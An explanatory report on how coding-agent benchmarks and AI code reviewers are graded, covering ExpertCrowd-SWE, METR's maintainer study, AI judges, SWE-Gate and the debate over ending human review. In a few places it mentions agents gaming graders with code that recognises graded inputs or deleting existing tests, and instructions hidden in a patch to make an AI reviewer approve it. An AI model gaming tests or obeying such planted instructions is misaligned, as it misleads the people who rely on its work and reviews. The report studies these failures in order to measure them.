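The grader consists of weighted criteria, with a median of ten per task. Most are programs that check behaviour through a public interface. Ten tasks also have a criterion that an AI judge scores, but together these carry less than 1% of the benchmark's weight. An author can mark a criterion as a blocker, which limits the score to a fixed cap if it fails. Fourteen tasks also have gates, which are conditions that carry no weight but reduce the score to zero if the patch violates them. With *w* for the weight of each criterion and *c* for the patch's result on it, from 0 to 1, the rule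 is:

```
score = 0                        if any gate fails
score = min(sum of w × c, cap)   if no gate fails but a blocker does
score = sum of w × c             otherwise
```

Suppose the original `parse_duration`, which handles only texts such as "1h30m", were a task of this kind. The request asks for durations with missing parts, for days, and for capital letters. The author chooses these criteria and a cap of 0.60:

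| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| **"45m" gives 45** | 0.3 |
| **"2h" gives 120 (blocker)** | 0.2 |
| **"1d2h" gives 1,560** | 0.3 |
| **"1H30M" gives 90** | 0.2 |

There is also one gate, which requires the repository's existing tests to be unchanged and to pass. Four patches would then score as follows:

| Patch | Weighted sum | Score | Pass/fail verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does everything** | 1.0 | 1.0 | Pass |
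| **Fails only on "2h"** | 0.8 | 0.6 | Fail |
| **Ignores days and capital letters** | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fail |
| **Does everything but deletes an old test** | 1.0 | 0 | Fail |

The cap lowers the second patch's score by 0.2, but that patch still scores higher than the third, which handles everything the author considered essential. A lower cap would reverse their order. The weights and the cap reflect the author's opinion of what matters, and another engineer might rank the same patches differently.

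### Calibration and control patches

ExpertCrowd-SWE builds Kim's check into its production process. The task-packaging software runs the grader on three versions of the code and finishes only if all three get the right score. The reference solution must score 1 and pass every criterion. The untouched code and a version with only an added comment must each score 0 and fail every criterion.

Under this rule, a regression check can't be a criterion of its own. In the example, a check that "1h30m" still gives 90 would pass on the untouched code, so the author has to put it in a gate or combine it with a check of something new. 86 of the 100 tasks have no gates, so their protection against regressions depends on how carefully the authors combined old and new behaviour in the criteria. SWE-bench is more systematic here, with a median of 51 pass-to-pass tests per task.

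A grader could also satisfy the calibration rule by accepting the reference solution and nothing else. Nearly half of the tasks therefore come with control patches, whose correct verdict the author knows in advance:

| Control patch | Required result | Tasks | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A different valid solution** | Pass | 35 | False rejection |
| **A cheat, such as code that recognises the graded inputs** | Fail | 30 | False acceptance |
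| **A lazy patch or one that does nothing** | Low score | 42 | False acceptance |

A single control patch could have exposed many of the faults in earlier benchmarks. For pylint-4551, renaming `get_annotation` in the gold patch and rerunning the tests would have been enough.

The other 65 tasks have no alternative valid solution among their control patches, so calibration doesn't test whether their graders would accept one. Vrdoljak and colleagues had a senior engineer examine every task along with attempts by leading models, and that engineer may have noticed good solutions that the grader rejected. But the team has not published a rate of false rejections, and it can't be calculated from the control patches because authors had to correct each grader until it judged all of those patches correctly. The team plans to have an independent judge review a sample of agents' attempts and to publish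 how often the judge's verdicts differ from the graders' results.

### What 67.3% means

In October 2026, the researchers ran each of seven models five times on each task. The margins in the table show how much a score might change with a different selection of similar tasks.

| Model | Score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
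| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 67.3% ± 4.7 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 63.7% ± 5.5 | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 46.5% ± 3.7 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 40.0% ± 4.3 | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| **Qwen 3.8 Max** | 33.5% ± 3.3 | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 32.5% ± 3.7 | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 32.2% ± 3.5 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

On SWE-bench, a score of 67.3% would mean that the agent resolved about two-thirds of the tasks. Here, Opus 5.5 earned full credit in about a quarter of its runs. With partial credit, Opus scores about one and a half times as high as Fable 5.1, but it earns full credit three times as often.

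Vrdoljak and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that pass/fail grading would put the bottom four models between 1% and 4%. At that level, a model's rank depends on a few runs. Qwen's 1.0% is five runs out of 500, and DeepSeek's 3.0% is 15. Partial credit uses information from every run, and it separates Gemini clearly from the three models below it.

Partial credit also limits the damage from an unfair criterion. If a task has ten criteria, each with an independent 2% chance of rejecting a correct solution, that solution would lose two points on average with partial credit but would fail 18% of the time with pass/fail grading. The full-credit rates in the table may therefore be too low for the same reason that scores on SWE-bench Pro can be. But someone who wants to merge an agent's work without repairing it first will care more about full credit, because a programmer would still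 have to finish a patch that does two-thirds of what was asked.

The order of the top two models also depends on the measure. Opus has the higher average, but GPT-6 Astra has more tasks on which it earns full credit in all five runs. The 3.6-point gap between their scores is not statistically significant.

That gap also depends on how the team treated runs that reached the limit on steps or output. It discarded and repeated them, including 27 runs by Opus, 55 by Gemini and none by Astra. On DeepSWE, according to Epoch AI, an agent that reaches its limit on time or text fails the attempt. If the team had counted those 27 runs as zeros among Opus's 500, Opus would have scored about 64%, level with Astra. Unfinished work can earn partial credit, so grading those runs might have lowered Opus's score by less.

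Failed blockers capped the scores of 7.8% of all runs, and failed gates reduced another 2.3% to zero. Removing both rules would raise Opus's score by 3.7 points and leave the ranking unchanged. Some of the gates enforce instructions that every agent receives, such as leaving existing tests alone. Others need more scrutiny. On a task from Asynq, a program that manages job queues, Opus scored zero on all five runs while DeepSeek averaged 75.6%. The researchers say the rules caught behaviour here that ordinary tests would reward. They may be right, but a gate that required more than the request did would produce the same scores.

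### Faults that calibration misses

Liu and colleagues also ran reference solutions through ReviveBench's graders, but this did not prevent the 28 defects, 24 of which caused graders to reject correct work. This check missed many of the defects because the reference solution and the grader had the same mistake.

Some graders required more accuracy than the method in the instructions could achieve. The team found these graders by solving each case exactly as instructed and measuring the remaining error. The first time it did this, it found four error limits that could not be met, and it deleted one case.

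Other defects became apparent because several models gave the same "wrong" answer. In an accounting task, three models produced identical foreign-currency amounts that contradicted the reference, which used a scale factor that the instructions had never defined. In a task about industrial controllers, three models followed an example in the instructions and logged an event one cycle earlier than the reference did. The reference program had generated the expected results, so checking the program against those results could never reveal the error. The team recommends working out some expected results by hand.

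When several models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong. In one case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The reference had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring it, while the grading code had measured it without repairing it.

The hardest task in ExpertCrowd-SWE, adding an export format to a compiler called CirC, might merit a similar investigation. Each of the seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. The task may simply be very hard, but if the models all fail the same criteria in the same way, the criteria are worth rechecking.

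One of the two defects that let wrong work pass in ReviveBench came from a lenient pass mark. The grader for circuit designs required only 90% of the cases to pass, so it gave full marks when 12 of 13 designs passed, even though the checker had proved the other one wrong. Partial credit carries the same risk, which blockers are meant to limit.

The ratio of 24 to two probably exaggerates how much more common false rejections are, because people investigate when a strong model fails unexpectedly but not when a wrong program passes. Zhang and colleagues looked for both kinds of error by giving graders deliberately wrong and deliberately varied solutions, and found that the graders were mostly too lenient. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, 91 of the suspected faults that survived their review made a grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. An audit's counts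 of the two errors can therefore be compared only if it tests both good and bad solutions.

### The author's judgement, and what it costs

Inherited tests and the requests they grade come from different people, who may never have compared the two. An engineer who writes both can make them agree, but will find it hard to notice what the request leaves out, having already seen the answer. A 148-word request for a 471-line change leaves out a great deal. Authors may rely on discoverable conventions, so in every task they must judge what the request can omit. A convention that seems obvious to one engineer can seem arbitrary to another, as with the "0-0-0" that Django's developers expected for an impossible date.

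In ExpertCrowd-SWE, that judgement comes from few people. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but 17 of them wrote the final 100 tasks, about six each. If some authors write stricter graders than others, tasks by the same author will be similarly strict. The published margins of error are calculated as if the tasks were independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. DeepSWE has a similar number of tasks, whereas the automated process behind *SWE-rebench V2* produced 32,079.

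Toptal, like Datacurve, has a commercial reason to show that expert work makes better benchmarks. It also keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private to keep them out of training data, which protects the scores from memorisation but prevents others from auditing most of the graders.

Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks partly because leading models did badly on them, so the scores don't estimate how often those models would succeed on ordinary requests. The selection also favours tasks with unfair graders, because unfair graders make models fail too. For the same reason, OpenAI found many faults among the tasks that o3 had failed. Authors had to investigate any task on which Claude Opus 5 scored zero in all five trial runs, but this check would miss a single unfair criterion, which would leave the score well above zero.

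The selection may also explain part of why the benchmark separates models. Four of the seven models (the top two plus Gemini and DeepSeek) were within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE in early October 2026, but they span 34.8 points on this benchmark. Partial credit and different software for running the agents could also contribute, and the researchers don't claim to have separated these causes.

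### Having a model write the grader

Engineers' time is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues tried to automate the work. Their system, Veritas, has a coding agent write a grader from the request and the original code, without access to a reference solution, official tests or other agents' attempts. Veritas also supplies a list of the evidence available to the grader when it runs, a library of rules from fields such as finance and law, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is to make each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, for instance by checking an error's type rather than its exact message.

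The researchers measured agreement with the official graders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. With *p* for the observed agreement and *e* for the agreement expected by chance, it is:

```
kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Veritas reached a kappa of 0.720, counting a missing verdict as an error, while the best of seven ordinary coding agents reached 0.693 with the same model. A second run of Veritas gave 0.741, so its lead is not much larger than the variation between runs. The cases were also easy, because the graders had to tell the gold patch from an empty patch and from a copy of the gold patch with one line missing. Real agents make many other kinds of mistake.

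On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, Veritas's graders rejected 89% of the damaged solutions that the official tests reject, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests in SWEPatchTest were similarly strict.

Asking for more checks makes this worse. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, removing the nine principles lowered kappa from 0.787 to 0.250, because the agent wrote more checks, which rejected more correct work. More than half of Veritas's graders on Terminal-Bench would also fail ExpertCrowd-SWE's calibration rule, which requires the reference solution to score 1. An engineer who supplied that solution would immediately see that the grader was wrong, but Veritas is designed for tasks that have no reference solution.

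## Review by maintainers and by AI judges

A grader can check only what its author thought of, while maintainers read the whole patch and can object to anything in it. Their decisions are therefore closer to what most people want a benchmark score to predict. But maintainers have little time and don't always agree, so researchers increasingly use language models as reviewers instead.

### METR's maintainer study

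In March 2026, METR compared test results on SWE-bench Verified with the decisions of four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches, and METR used the other 31 only for a small check on false rejections.

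METR mixed 47 of the developers' own merged patches with the agents' patches and did not tell the maintainers who had written each one. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would a real pull request, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to include any.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. On average, the models' merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below their test scores. But the maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them years earlier. METR therefore divided each merge rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the developers' would score 100%. For example, a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%.

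This adjustment reduces the average gap to 24.2 points. The averages below follow from the two published gaps:

| | Test score | Merge rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before adjustment** | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| **After dividing the merge rate by 0.68** | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

The 68% acceptance rate comes from only 47 human patches, so it could be off by about 13 points either way, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%, which is substantial in either case.

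The human patches also had an advantage because developers had already revised them to address colleagues' objections, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches. Without these advantages, the human acceptance rate would probably have been lower and the adjusted gap smaller.

Most of the human patches that the maintainers rejected needed little more work. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore repeated the comparison with a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if it was more than 80% of the way there. The models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

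### Wrong patches and unwelcome patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the issue, had bugs, or broke other code, and the tests should have caught them. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers have good reason to send these back, but the patches should still pass a benchmark that measures only whether the issue is fixed. The 24.2 points include both kinds of rejection, so they overstate how much the tests inflate scores by accepting wrong patches.

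The reasons also show changes that the test scores did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its patches passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches and may have been stricter than the others. METR split scikit-learn's patches between two maintainers, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree about the same patch.

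Better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems, so METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. The maintainers reviewed the code without automated checks, and the newest model dates from September 2025. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference is not significant at the 5% level, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release.

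METR also estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. These figures are rough, because the tasks in Verified don't vary much in length.

### How AI judges work

An AI judge is a language model that grades an agent's work. The simplest kind takes the issue and the patch as input and outputs "resolved" or "not resolved". Another kind uses a rubric, a list of statements such as "the function accepts durations without minutes". The judge marks each statement as met or unmet, and a fixed rule turns the marks into a score.

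Both maintainers and AI judges may be able to run the code. Suppose an agent's version of `parse_duration` returns 2 for "2h". A reviewer who only reads the patch has to trace the code line by line to find this out, while one with a command line can call the function and see the result. Both still have to infer from the issue that the function should return 120, the duration in minutes.

### Judges that only read the patch

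In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three models judge patches by 35 versions of mini-SWE-agent for 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw the issue and the patch but could not run anything. The table gives the median across the 35 agents.

| Judge | Accepted patches that had failed the tests | Rejected patches that had passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 65.7% | 9.6% |
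| **GPT-5 mini** | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 40.0% | 22.2% |

The tests cause some of these disagreements. Li gave a sample of the disputed patches to another model, GPT-5.5, along with the developers' fix and tests. It agreed with the majority of judges on 23% of the failed patches they had accepted and 49% of the passing patches they had rejected. Allowing for errors in the tests lowered the judges' average acceptance of failed patches by only two to four points.

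A more serious problem for benchmarks is that the judges were more lenient towards stronger agents. On the same tasks, they accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. The judges could therefore exaggerate improvements. When the agent used Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4, its test score was 4.0 points higher, which could be chance, but its scores from all three judges were significantly higher, by 10 to 16 points.

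Correcting for a judge's known error rates made comparisons between agent versions less accurate. Li measured each judge's error rates on an older version of an agent and used them to correct the newer version's score, which raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5. The correction divides by 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* is the share of wrong patches that the judge accepts and *b* is the share of correct patches that it rejects. For these judges, the divisor was typically between 0.2 and 0.4, so the correction multiplied any change in the error rates between versions by up to five.

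### Judges that can run the code

Judges with more tools also miss many mistakes. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude models 90 Django patches that had all passed Verified's tests. The researchers classified 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stricter SWE-ABS tests and rechecking every label. The models could read the repository and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access. The researchers also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

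| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 67% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 65% | 49% | 9% | 5 cents |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 78% | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

These patches are harder to judge than Li's, because each wrong one had already passed a set of tests. The labels are also debatable. Another model checked whether the issue required the behavior that each wrong patch got wrong, and judged that it did for only six patches and did not for 32. At high effort, Opus accepted one of the six and 17 of the 32. Six patches are too few to establish an error rate, but many of the apparent mistakes may be defensible readings of the issue.

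The reviewers' comments support this interpretation. Across all models and effort settings, they accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the patch wrong but decided it didn't justify rejection.

AI judges can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a set of small buggy programs. The models often rejected correct code, and more elaborate prompts made this worse, much as extra checks did for Veritas.

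AI judges may do better when they can compare a patch with a known fix. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), an AI judge compared patches for the Linux kernel with the developers' fixes, and it agreed with people making the same comparison about 90% of the time, on 79 bugs. A benchmark can supply such a fix, but a programmer reviewing a new patch usually doesn't have one.

### sudo L7

An engineer can also tell a judge what to look for. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 tasks from Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models. Experienced engineers wrote the tasks, 38 of which use private production codebases. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster". Each task has a hidden rubric, and the median number of criteria per rubric is 22.

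The grader is GPT-6 Sol, which reads a record of everything the agent did, inspects the code and can run it. For 44 tasks, it also receives the output of automated checks, mostly the repository's own tests. The grader uses these results only as evidence, not as a score. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion in the two highest levels of importance. More than half of those criteria cover things other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent warned the user about a risk or reported its work truthfully.

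In one task, a user of a charity app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built the feature and wrote 267 tests, which all passed. But the app already had that feature, and the rubric gives an agent credit for pointing that out. No test of the new code could have revealed this mistake. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, with 52.2% of its attempts passing.

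To find out whether a model can apply such rubrics, the team compared three other models' verdicts with those of software engineers. On 293 verdicts from five tasks, each model agreed with the main engineer 85% or 86% of the time. A second engineer agreed with the first 85% of the time. That sounds as good as a person, but there are several reasons for caution:

- When all the model graders agreed on a verdict, both engineers saw it before making their own decision. This probably raised the agreement between the engineers as well as their agreement with the models.
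- The figures don't correct for chance. If two raters each passed three-quarters of the criteria at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. An observed agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.6.
- GPT-6 Sol was not one of the three models in the published comparison. Heiner and colleagues say that an internal comparison found it on par with other leading models.
- The models differed more when choosing the better of two attempts. Gemini 4 Argon matched the main engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, but GPT-6 Astra on only nine.

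The study reports agreement on individual criteria, but the benchmark score depends on about six per task. If the grader judged each one correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, a perfect attempt would pass only 38% of the time. Fable 5.2's score of 52.2% suggests that the grader makes fewer errors on the important criteria, or that its errors cluster in a few attempts. Measuring how often people agree with the final pass or fail verdict would show how reliable that verdict is.

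### Training a judge on test results

Developers can train a judge on past attempts instead of giving it a rubric. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to read the full record of an agent's attempt and decide whether the attempt had solved the issue. The model first learned from explanations that GPT-5.5 wrote after comparing successful and failed attempts at the same issues. Hu and Chong then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the test results.

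| | Accuracy | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| **After learning from explanations** | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| **After reinforcement learning** | 78% | 85% | 64% |

Before training, the model recognised only 51 of 14,704 failed attempts. After training, its accuracy on the test set was 78%. Always answering "yes" would have given about 66%, the share of attempts in the test set that were successful. On attempts from R2E-Gym, one of the three sources, the trained model reached 62%, below the 68% that always answering "yes" would have given.

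This training also teaches the judge to repeat the tests' mistakes. If an unfair test rejects a good patch, the judge earns a reward for rejecting it too. Hu and Chong also use test results to measure the judge's accuracy, so their figures can't show whether it has learned to recognise correct patches or only to predict what flawed tests will accept.

### When one model grades another

Using one model to grade another has a similar problem, because both may make the same mistakes. One possible cause is favouritism towards related models, for which Li found mixed evidence in earlier data on agents that use websites. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failed attempts 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's 7.9 points less often. In sudo L7, an OpenAI model grades two other OpenAI models, yet three Claude models lead the ranking, so favouritism did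 not decide first place.

Shared memory of the fixes may matter more. Shen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write the developers' fix from the issue text alone, and for more than half of the issues it reproduced every changed line that the issue didn't already contain. When reviewing patches at high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong ones for issues whose fixes it fully remembered, compared with 31% for other issues. It may accept a patch for resembling the remembered fix, although those issues may also be harder to review.

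Researchers also use models to check the judges. GPT-5 helped write the SWE-ABS tests behind Shen and colleagues' labels, and Claude Opus 5.5, which had already served as one of the reviewers, decided which of those tests the issues supported. Li had GPT-5.5 resolve disagreements between tests and other OpenAI models. A type of error that all these models miss would not show up in any of the resulting error rates. Li acknowledges that review by people is still needed.

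### Turning review comments into tests

Tests can check for some of the problems maintainers object to. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses requirements collected from real code reviews, such as keeping a program compatible with older code. A language model found places in other repositories where the same requirement would make sense, inserted a bug there and wrote two tests. A functional test checks whether a patch fixes the bug, and a constraint test checks whether it also meets the reviewer's requirement. The benchmark has 303 such tasks from 75 Python repositories.

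In one task, a program accepts data of a type that it can't export. A good patch must raise an error, and the constraint says that the error message must name the unsupported type. To show that the two requirements are separate, every task has to produce these results:

| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| **With the inserted bug** | Fails | Not required |
| **Raises an error without naming the type** | Passes | Fails |
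| **Raises an error that names the type** | Passes | Passes |

Four models attempted each task twice, once with a description of the constraint and once without. The totals for all four, partly calculated from the published rates, are:

| | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Patches that fixed the bug** | 706 | 644 |
| **Of these, patches that violated the constraint** | 346 (49%) | 221 (34%) |
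| **Patches that met both requirements** | 360 | 423 |

He and colleagues conclude that functional tests overestimate how well agents meet the full requirements of a task. The 221 violations support this, because the agents had received the constraints and still didn't follow them. The 346 violations in the other column are less clear evidence. An agent can't know that an error message must name a type unless it is told, and failing it for that is unfair in the same way as many SWE-bench tests. But a good programmer should anticipate other constraints, such as not breaking existing users' code.

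The 34% is not an estimate for ordinary pull requests, because He et al. kept only tasks in which a natural fix could violate the constraint. They also discarded review comments that a test couldn't check, including those about naming and formatting, so the benchmark covers only part of what METR's maintainers called code quality.

### Measuring code quality automatically

Tools that analyse code without running it can cover some of the rest. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) compared an earlier and a later model from each of two families on SWE-bench Lite. They used CodeQL, which searches for known kinds of faults, and CodeScene, which rates how easy code is to maintain. They also measured processor time and memory use while the tests ran.

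Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. DeepSeek V3.2 also solved 133, while DeepSeek R1 solved 79. The researchers then compared each pair on the tasks both models had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. On these, neither tool showed a significant difference between the earlier and later models. Opus 4.6's patches used about 2% more memory than Sonnet 4's, which is too little to matter.

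The study could easily have missed a real difference. CodeQL's results differed on only five of the 71 Claude tasks, and even if Opus had done better on all five, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The comparison also excludes the harder tasks that only the later models solved.

CodeQL reported more problems after the patch than before it for 50.5% of the developers' own (gold) patches, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches. Maintainers had merged all of the gold patches, so an increase in CodeQL warnings doesn't mean that a patch is unacceptable. METR's maintainers, by contrast, did see code quality improve between two Claude models, although the models and tasks were different from those in the CodeQL comparison.

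### The case against human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring people to review routine changes. Code review is supposed to find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep a team informed. Monperrus claims that agents can now do all of this faster and more cheaply. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and earlier research at Microsoft found that reviewers rarely catch deep errors. When agents write most of the code, people either become a bottleneck or approve patches without reading them properly.

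The point about bottlenecks has some support. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. METR's study also shows that human review is inconsistent, since maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had merged.

The evidence that agents can take over review is weaker. Monperrus presents no new data and relies mainly on SWE-bench scores above 80%. Those scores show that agents can write patches that pass tests, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many such patches. Writing a patch is also a different task from finding mistakes in one. Even at high effort, the best reviewer in Shen and colleagues' experiment accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

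That experiment doesn't show that people would do better. A fair comparison would give people and AI reviewers the same wrong patches, which neither METR nor Shen and colleagues did. An AI reviewer could still be useful as an additional check. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, Opus at high effort would raise the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83% to 91%, for about 12 cents per review.

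Monperrus acknowledges that a model reviewing code may miss the same mistakes it makes when writing it, and suggests requiring several different agents to agree before a merge. This would help somewhat. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort both rejected 22 of the wrong patches, and each caught some that the other missed. If either could block a merge, they would have stopped 34 of the 55 and let 21 through. Reviewers from different companies might overlap less, but Li's three judges, from two companies, were all more lenient towards stronger agents, and a majority vote did not remove this bias.

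Someone could also hide instructions in a patch that tell the AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus says no defence fully solves this.

Monperrus would still have people decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and anything an AI reviewer flags as uncertain. Flagging would have helped in many of Shen and colleagues' cases. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 163 named a specific problem with how the code worked, so a person who read the comments as well as the verdict would have had a chance to stop the patch. Another 106 raised no concern.

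## What the scores show about real software engineering

People use benchmark scores to support three different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **Model A is better than model B at these tasks** | Both models attempt the same tasks with the same agent software, the gap is too large to be chance, and neither grading errors nor memorised fixes favour one model |
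| **An agent can fix 80% of such issues** | Known rates of false acceptance and false rejection, a check for memorised fixes, and tasks that represent the issues in question |
| **An agent can do an engineer's work** | Results from ordinary work, including work that no test can grade |

The agent software matters even in a simple comparison of two models. Brand and Denain report that a custom setup raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%. That 7.9-point gain is nearly as large as the spread among the top 30 agents at the end of 2025.

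Better tests and newer tasks would help with the claims about ranking and the share of issues fixed. They would help less with the claim about an engineer's work, because a benchmark can include only work it can grade.

### How the need for a grader selects the tasks

Only about one pull request in 40 made it into SWE-bench, since each needed a linked issue, a test that the fix made pass and old code that still installed. Much of what engineers do could never meet those conditions:

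- Before anyone reported a bug in `parse_duration`, somebody had to decide that users should type "1h30m" instead of choosing hours and minutes from two menus. No test of the function can show whether that was a good idea.
- A test can check that a page contains a button, but not whether people understand what the button does.
- A server that fails only under heavy traffic may work perfectly in the container where the tests run.
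- The harness starts every task from a clean copy of the code, so a patch that makes the next ten changes harder costs the agent nothing.

Benchmarks also leave out vague requests. On its Scale Labs site, Scale AI criticises other benchmarks for removing ambiguous issues, because real developers have to deal with them. But it had people rewrite the issues in its own benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, until little ambiguity remained.

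Brand and Denain examined the tasks left in SWE-bench Verified. The developers who screened the tasks made the time estimates below, which are for an engineer who knows the codebase.

| Estimated time to fix | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 15 minutes** | 39% | 5 |
| **15 minutes to 1 hour** | 52% | 14 |
| **1 to 4 hours** | 8% | 50 |
| **Over 4 hours** | 3 tasks | Not given |

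The time estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the group with the shortest estimates, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But the estimates rise with the amount of code changed, so they are probably a fair guide to which tasks are larger.

Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classifies 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Five projects supply more than 80% of the tasks, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain attribute the tasks' small size to the selection process, because a merged pull request that also changes the tests is likely to be a small, isolated bug fix.

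A score that counts every task equally also gives little weight to the long ones. Suppose the tasks in the four groups average 10 minutes, 35 minutes, two and a half hours and six hours. An agent that solved every task under an hour and no others would score 91%, but it would do only about 60% of the work, measured in an engineer's time.

Benchmark tasks are also worded differently from real requests. *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026) compared the issues in Verified and Pro with requests that people had typed to coding agents. Of the real requests, 88% stated only the problem, with little or no context, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. Lee then reworded 381 benchmark tasks in several ways without changing the underlying task or gold patch. Realistic wording lowered the scores of seven models by an average of 6.4 points and sometimes changed their ranking. Stating the desired behaviour and the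 reason for the request made a significant difference, while including steps to reproduce the bug had no measurable benefit.

Some of those 6.4 points may come from false rejections, as happened when agents attempted SWE-bench Pro without its added requirements. Outside a benchmark, the person who made the request could also answer the agent's questions or correct its first attempt.

Some newer benchmarks try to include the missing kinds of work. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) uses short requests that read like messages from a colleague. An AI agent grades each submitted solution by following expert-written recipes to write tests that suit it, so the requests don't have to name any functions. The scores then depend on how well that agent writes tests. In SWEPatchTest, the best generated tests accepted only about half of the correct patches, although they were written without expert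 recipes.

APEX-SWE, a benchmark from the company Mercor, covers two other neglected areas: connecting separate systems, and observability, which means using logs and similar data to find out what a running program is doing. According to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Fable 5 solved 65.5% of the tasks in June 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%. LLM Stats, which tracks published results, lists Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A model can therefore score near 100% on Verified and still fail many other software tasks. The 30-point difference doesn't show that Fable 5 is worse at this kind of work than at fixing bugs, because the APEX-SWE tasks may be harder.

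### Trials with working developers

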